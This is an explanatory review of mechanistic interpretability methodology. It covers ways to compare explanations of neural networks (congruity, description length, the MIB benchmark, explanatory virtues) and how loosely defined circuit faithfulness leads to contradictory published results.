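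Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They turned each into a transformer and generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also detected partial similarity.

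Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret Pythia 160M and apply the result to Pythia 2.8B. However, models in a family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. The two smallest Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with one GPT-2 model each, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

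Congruity scores from different tasks aren't comparable. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. They treated the congruity for all tokens, 0.48, as the baseline, even though it is higher than the 0.43 that indicated a resemblance between sorting algorithms.

They also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the two sets of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ the distance between the models' activations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ the spread within each set. Under some technical assumptions,

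$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - c}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ collect error terms, and $L$ limits how much the step from circuits to activations can stretch distances. Very different activations therefore show that the interpretations differ. Similar activations show much less, because if each set has a spread of 5, the interpretations could still be about 10 apart. Simple, abstract algorithms tend to have widely spread implementations, so the guarantee is weakest for the explanations people most want.

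The procedure depends on the alterations in step 1, which determine the level of detail at which it compares interpretations. It doesn't apply to labels, context sets or single directions. It also can't settle a dispute over two explanations of the same model, because it compares models and there is only one. The definition could help there if someone found a network that implements one explanation and not the other. Neither the definition nor the procedure can show which explanation is better.

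### Description length

Another approach measures explanations in bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation $E$ of some data $D$ minimises

$$L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

where $L(E)$ is the length of the explanation and $L(D \mid E)$ is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it.

This makes it possible to compare a label with a context set. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 test words. Picking out one word takes about 10 bits, so listing all ten takes about 100 bits, with no corrections needed. The label "days of the week" might take 30 bits. If it is wrong about two words, identifying them takes another 20, for a total of 50. But the label is only this short if the reader already knows what the days of the week are. If the reader needed a 100-bit definition, the list would be shorter.

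Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the principle to whole models. They accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. They look for the simplest explanation that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, rather than minimising the sum of explanation length and corrections, since researchers have the complete model. The two rules can select different explanations. Suppose one explanation takes 50 bits plus 40 bits of corrections and another takes 80 plus 5. The second has the smaller sum, but a researcher who tolerates up to 50 bits of corrections would choose the first because it is shorter.

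Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's outputs, and they also require that a reader be able to reconstruct each component, within some tolerance, from that component's explanation. This excludes a description such as "a mathematical function", which is short and true of every component but useless.

A circuit is harder to put on this scale. Naming 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes about 95 bits, but those heads contain roughly five million weights, and the reader can't run the circuit without the weights. Any comparison with a label therefore depends mainly on whether we assume the reader already has the model.

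Description length has been most useful for comparing explanations of the same type. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way to compress activations. Sparsity alone favours one active feature from a dictionary of a million over two from a dictionary of a thousand. But it takes about 20 bits to identify one feature in a million, and about 10 bits to identify each of two features in a thousand, so the larger dictionary doesn't reduce the total number of bits needed to identify the active features. On images of handwritten digits, features for substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

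To compare description lengths, researchers also have to agree on what they are describing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a model's activations, while its own method, VPD, shortens the description of the weights that matter on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, which both methods only approximate. If one method's description took fewer bits than the other's, that wouldn't show that it explains the computation better.

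### The MIB benchmark

A benchmark compares methods on a fixed set of models, tasks and interventions. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, includes indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating an algorithm's variables in the model.

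For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, the first track uses the faithfulness

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit gap between the right answer and the answer to a paired input, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. Each method supplies circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's edges. Two scores summarise them:

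$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Suppose a method leaves out heads that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name movers, and gets a faithfulness of 1.5 at every circuit size. Its CPR is 1.5, better than the 1 that a perfect copy of the model would get, but its CMD is 0.5, worse than the copy's 0. CPR is therefore more suitable for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining what the model does.

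MIB compares circuits made of different parts by converting their sizes to numbers of edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a quarter of its dimensions counts as a quarter of those edges. This puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75.

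The scores also depend very little on small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to read, because circuits with at most 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, which is about as good as the best published score for GPT-2 small on this task (0.02).

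The choice of ablation also affects the ranking. MIB replaces the removed parts with values from the paired input, and methods that search with the same replacement do best. In the GPT-2 example, searching with average values instead raised the CMD for edges from 0.03 to 0.29. *CircuitKIT* warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

In the original MIB results, the best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching that measures gradients at several points between the two inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight newer methods. Combining several methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, up from 1.85 for the original winner. At that score, the circuits typically favour the right name far more strongly than the model does, so a record CPR is not evidence that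 a circuit describes the model well. Discarding edges whose effects changed sign between samples of data worked well for CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depends on the score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a method called RelP on Llama 3.1. Compared with the original MIB results, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

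### Different objects in one contest

The track for variables comes closer to comparing different explanation objects, because it tests neurons, principal components, sparse autoencoder features and learned directions on the same task of predicting the model's answer after an interchange intervention.

Suppose the right answer to the first question is the second option, labelled C, and the fourth option is labelled A. In the second question, the right answer is the fourth option, labelled D. If a researcher swaps only the position of the right answer from the second question into the first, the model should answer A. If the swap carries over the letter instead, the model should answer D.

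The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Neurons" here are individual dimensions of the residual stream.

| What the researchers swap | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
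| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| A subspace found by distributed alignment search | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |

The sparse autoencoder features did worse than neurons on both variables. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the researchers used the same supervised method to select features and neurons. In a separate run on the multiple-choice task, *PLOT* also got a lower score for these features than for principal components (0.756 against 0.857). Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it can build its directions for the variable in question, whereas the sparse autoencoder's training did not target that variable.

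Later entries scored higher by adding non-linear functions during training. On a task about the attributes of cities, this raised average accuracy for the continent attribute in Llama 3.1 8B from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues caution that the gain may come from the flexibility of non-linear maps rather than from anything in the model.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) showed in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that this score uses little of the algorithm. They replaced the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. With equal data and training, this performed about as well as distributed alignment search. A high score is therefore evidence about one variable's effect on the answer, and much weaker evidence for the rest of the algorithm.

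They also found that the benchmark can favour a less accurate account of the model. They trained one subspace on the right answers to science questions and another on the model's own answers. When the swapped-in values came from a question the model had got wrong, the first subspace reproduced the model's answer 72.1% of the time and the second 85.9%. But MIB excludes such questions, and on its measure the first subspace scored slightly higher, at 71.45% against 70.03%.

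MIB doesn't cover labels or context sets. It also doesn't score the roles that researchers assign to a circuit's parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for scoring those roles.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to cover every type of explanation with a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These are the most important for comparing methods:

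| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The known data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The explanation narrows down what we should expect to see |
| Co-explanation | It predicts several observations together better than one at a time |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that its authors didn't have |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
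| Being hard to vary | No small edit improves the balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Nomologicity | It draws on general laws |

Most of these have formulas. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, co-explanation is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two neurons a 50% chance of being active but implies that they are always active together. If both are active, their joint probability is 0.5, and the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of co-explanation. Unification is the co-explanation we should expect before seeing the data.

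Ayonrinde and Jaburi then judge how fully four methods address each virtue. Clustering a model's inputs or activations gives falsifiable explanations, but it doesn't identify causes, so it doesn't meet their definition of a mechanistic explanation. Sparse autoencoder explanations do well on simplicity but are too easy to vary, because researchers can keep adding features, and features with little effect on the output act as free parameters. Circuits identify causes, but researchers usually study them one task at a time and have no laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest because they take both accuracy and simplicity into account.

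This ranking is less useful than the list. A compact proof evaluates an explanation that came from another method, so ranking it against circuits compares a test with the things it tests. The marks also apply to methods as a whole, and a careless circuit can be worse than a careful sparse autoencoder. To compare two particular explanations, you would need the probabilities in the formulas, which you can't get from a label or a circuit without further assumptions.

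The list also gives no rule for weighing one virtue against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they don't say how much accuracy to give up for a simpler one. They acknowledge that the field hasn't settled on a measure of simplicity. The choice of measure matters because counting active features and counting bits can favour different sparse autoencoders.

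### Testing the choice of object

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of explanation object as a hypothesis, which makes comparison part of every study. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population can perform the same function without it. One who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons or a small circuit would be enough. They ask only for evidence from neighbouring levels, not a search of every level. The right object also depends on the behaviour, and they cite work in which changing individual interpretable neurons did alter a network's output.

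Their examples suggest two signs of a failed choice, though they don't specify what would count as one. One sign is that the object is too small to produce the effect, as single neurons were in the test with years. The other is that the object changes between training runs or models while something at a neighbouring level stays the same. For example, individual sparse autoencoder features vary with the random seed, but their subspaces don't.

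Some kinds of intervention can lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a system for a behavior. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches that seems essential for singing when researchers silence it suddenly. But birds recover their song after permanent damage to the region. It seemed essential because the sudden silencing also disrupted other regions downstream.

Working better can't be enough to justify choosing a larger object, because the whole network would then always be the best choice. The results for the position of the right answer in Gemma are more useful evidence, because a learned subspace did better than both a larger object and a smaller one. At the best layer, swapping the subspace scored 93%, compared with 77% for the whole vector and 84% for selected neurons. The whole vector probably does worse because it carries the answer's letter along with its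 position. Sparse autoencoder features scored 65%, so they look like a poor choice for this variable.

For the carried digit in Llama, every object did poorly, and the best method reached only 65% even at its best layer. When all the objects fail, the problem is more likely to be the proposed variable than the type of object. Sutter and colleagues found a more flexible alignment for this variable that scored well, but it is probably spurious.

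## How loose definitions produce contradictory results

Suppose one team reports that a circuit in GPT-2 small is 87% faithful, and a second team tests the same circuit on the same task and gets more than 100%. Both can be right, because faithfulness is loosely defined as how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the model. The teams made different choices about what counts as the rest, what to replace it with, and how to compare the outputs.

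### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, covers more of these choices than earlier work by Zhang and Nanda. It compares the tests in seven earlier studies and finds that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they removed nodes or edges, what they used as a replacement, and the direction of the test. A researcher can run the model on the original sentence and overwrite everything outside the circuit with values from an altered sentence, or run it on the altered sentence and restore only the circuit's activations. Both tests measure whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. But in the second, the restored heads can pass information to parts outside the circuit, which can then help produce the behaviour. The first test prevents this by overwriting those parts.

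The team then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, treated each token position separately, and recovered 87% of the model's logit gap.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference could be chance |
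| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Take the averages over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and the test closest to this description gave a median well above 100%.

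The choice in the last row of the table can change the score. Suppose the model's logit gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average gap. If we instead compute the recovery for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real sentences, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and the scores vary even more. A few reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own gap on those sentences was close to zero. The circuit also scored higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first.

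Other published circuits were just as sensitive. In one task, Pythia 2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If averages replace all the model's activations, it gets about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. If the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it gets none right, because they point to the wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0% with these replacements and did far better with averages. (This doesn't refute the researchers who found it, since they wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport and weren't looking for a complete circuit.)

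The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Tracr compiles a program into a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One such program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study tested three discovery methods that used values from other inputs, but judged them by a list of correct edges that assumed replacement with zero, so the methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the list that assumed values from other inputs and made all three methods select edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

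Similar choices affect more recent work. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored circuits in two ways. The first kept only the edges that the search had selected, and the second kept every outgoing edge of any component with a selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method.

### Circuits as estimates

These experiments mostly tested circuits that researchers had already found. The search for a circuit depends on similar choices, and also on which sentences the researcher happens to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the change in the model's output on input $x$ when edge $e$ takes its value from an altered input $x'$. The quantity of interest is the average over all relevant pairs,

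$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

Researchers estimate it from a limited number of pairs and then keep the edges with the highest estimates.

An edge's effect varies a lot from one input to another. In exact computations on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

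If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 inputs leaves an error of about 10%. This is good enough for many purposes, but the search has to keep or discard each edge, and an error of 10% can easily reverse the order of two edges with true scores of 1.00 and 0.95. If the search keeps only one of them, it may keep the wrong one.

To measure the consequences, the team drew 100 resampled versions of each dataset and repeated the search on each. The intersection over union of the resulting circuits averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. At that score, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Newly generated datasets gave a higher score of 0.79, which is odd because new data should also add sampling noise.

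Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. The team ran seven versions of the search on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for the task of completing a range of years. One version returned a circuit with 28 edges and another returned one with 10, and the two shared only three edges. Yet each circuit's answer differed from the model's on about 20% of the inputs, so a researcher who compared only the error rates would have considered the circuits equally good.

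Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that all these circuits are equally valid. Some of the variation could disappear with more data or better approximations. They studied three simple tasks, mainly with one family of search methods. However, they expect the same problem when other methods turn noisy scores into a list of edges.

### Do the conclusions change too?

Two circuits with different edges might still support the same conclusion. Ajay Mahale tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026). The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents explaining how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

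The study covers GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It varies the search method, the ablation, the altered sentences, the output measure, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation. One of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold.

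A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs with different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

This flip rate was 73.2%. The specifications produced nine different statements, so the highest possible rate was about 89%. The most common statement, that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%.

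Standardising any single choice doesn't solve the problem, although circuit size, which results from several choices, makes a big difference:

| What all specifications have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

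The seed determines which prompts the search uses. Sampling greatly affected the edges in the study by Méloux and colleagues, but it hardly affected the statements here.

The 27.1% is the most informative figure because it means that even among circuits of the same size, analysts would disagree more than a quarter of the time about where in the model the behaviour mainly takes place. The 73.2% partly reflects comparing circuits of 10 edges with circuits of 10,000. Most of the sparse circuits were late and most of the distributed ones were early, but both descriptions could be true of the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit runs from heads that detect the repeated name to later heads that copy the other one. A strict search might keep mainly the late part, while a looser one might add many early edges. The program has to name one part of the model, so its answers can contradict each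 other even when the circuits differ only in emphasis.

The size of the circuits also affects the comparison with chance. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 38.2% when the statement left out size, compared with 27.1% for the real ones. The search therefore does find something about the model. (The real circuits weren't steadier at every size. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits varied less, because a random selection that large touches nearly every component and almost always leads to the same statement.)

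Another limitation is that the threshold discarded 52.3% of the specifications, and did so unevenly. It kept nearly all those that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much damage removing the circuit does, but only 22% to 37% of those that used the other three measures. It also let through some very poor circuits, the smallest of which chose the right name only about 51% of the time, close to guessing. Few researchers would publish such circuits as explanations, so including them probably makes disagreement between competent analysts look more common than it is.

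Mahale wrote the program by hand, and a different one would give different numbers. Other ways of dividing circuits by size gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the choice of size cut-offs doesn't explain the result. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other tasks or larger models. Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia 160M.

### Two published explanations of one network

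In the best-documented contradiction, two teams studied the same small network and described different algorithms. The network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and learns to find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to "completely different conclusions". In their account, each neuron checks whether the combined permutation belongs to a particular set, such as the permutations that move the first object to fifth place. Each input permutation contributes a number, and the two numbers cancel if the combined permutation is in the set. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of object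 and place can identify any permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest. They also intervened on the network, and the results matched their account's predictions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value improved the network's predictions.

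Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had noticed real properties of the neurons. The matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account shuffle a small set of vectors, and this shuffling sorts the permutations into the groups that Stander and colleagues described. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how the neurons could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account allowed many sets of weights, including some that wouldn't solve the task.

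Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the second account can't describe, and got similar results. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. Compact proofs distinguished the explanations better. Across 100 networks, the combined account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, while the second account never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they warn that a poor guarantee may be due to a clumsy proof.

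Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the two explanations could not be compared because the experimental methods differed. That can't be the only reason, because the second team copied the first team's set-up. The teams also lacked a common standard for how much of a network's computation an algorithm must account for before the network counts as implementing it.

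### Different definitions for different aims

One reply is that researchers use different definitions because they want to know different things. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros to find a circuit that includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages to find the mechanism that determines which name. The two circuits can differ without contradicting each other. Similarly, one component of the toy network explained why the output varied but not how large it was.

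How precisely an explanation has to identify its object may also depend on the task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) suggests that steering a concept may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual components within that subspace.

This reply is right about many of the disagreements, and some of Mahale's flips probably come from specifications that address different questions. But other choices have nothing to do with researchers' aims. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from seven sentences per template, and no researcher is interested in how a circuit behaves with that number in particular. If using more sentences changes the score, the original score was less certain than it looked. A researcher's aim also can't justify a measure that doesn't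 measure what it is supposed to, such as a label score that doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

### Possible remedies

Preregistration means writing down the specification and the standard for success before seeing the results. Mahale did this, and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes so that neither would come as a surprise. Preregistration stops researchers from searching until they find a result that passes, but two teams could preregister different definitions of faithfulness and still contradict each other. A preregistered statistic can also mislead. Mahale's overall flip rate was higher for the real circuits than for random ones, and only a breakdown by size showed that this was an artefact.

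Reporting results across many settings addresses more of the problem. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its intersection over union averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more resampled datasets. Mahale suggests that regulators should accept a statement as evidence only if a large enough share of the defensible specifications produce it. The most lenient version of this rule requires 80%, but the most common statement in the study reached only 41.1%. Regulators could apply the rule without deciding which specification is best, but they would still have to decide which ones are defensible, and a company could make its statement look stable by listing only specifications that agree. Agreement also doesn't prove that a statement is correct, because all the specifications might share a mistake. The rule for circuits may be too strict, because circuits with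 different edges can have the same function.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out. For example, a paper might say that replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with three names preserves 87% of the average logit gap, and that other circuits might do as well, instead of saying "we found the circuit for indirect object identification". Another team could then check the claim and would know what result would contradict it.

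Joshi and colleagues also used language models to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In the main analysis, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, for example when a paper reports that a probe can detect a concept and says that the model "encodes" it. The figure was only 41.9% when the same language model worked from a fixed prompt without further checks. Agreement among seven models about the strength of the claims was also lower than the researchers had hoped. They warn that the study measures wording and doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong.

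Even their own materials classify "encodes" inconsistently, which shows how hard it is to standardise the words. The instructions for the language models list it among the strongest kinds of claim, while the checklist for researchers gives it as an example of the weakest kind, an association.

Formal rules might also give a false sense of rigour. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines intended as "guides, not doctrines", which researchers can keep revising on a public platform alongside replications and negative results. A statistics review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, as $R^2$ measures how much variation a regression explains. But this score would still depend on the ablation and the inputs, so researchers would have to report both with it.
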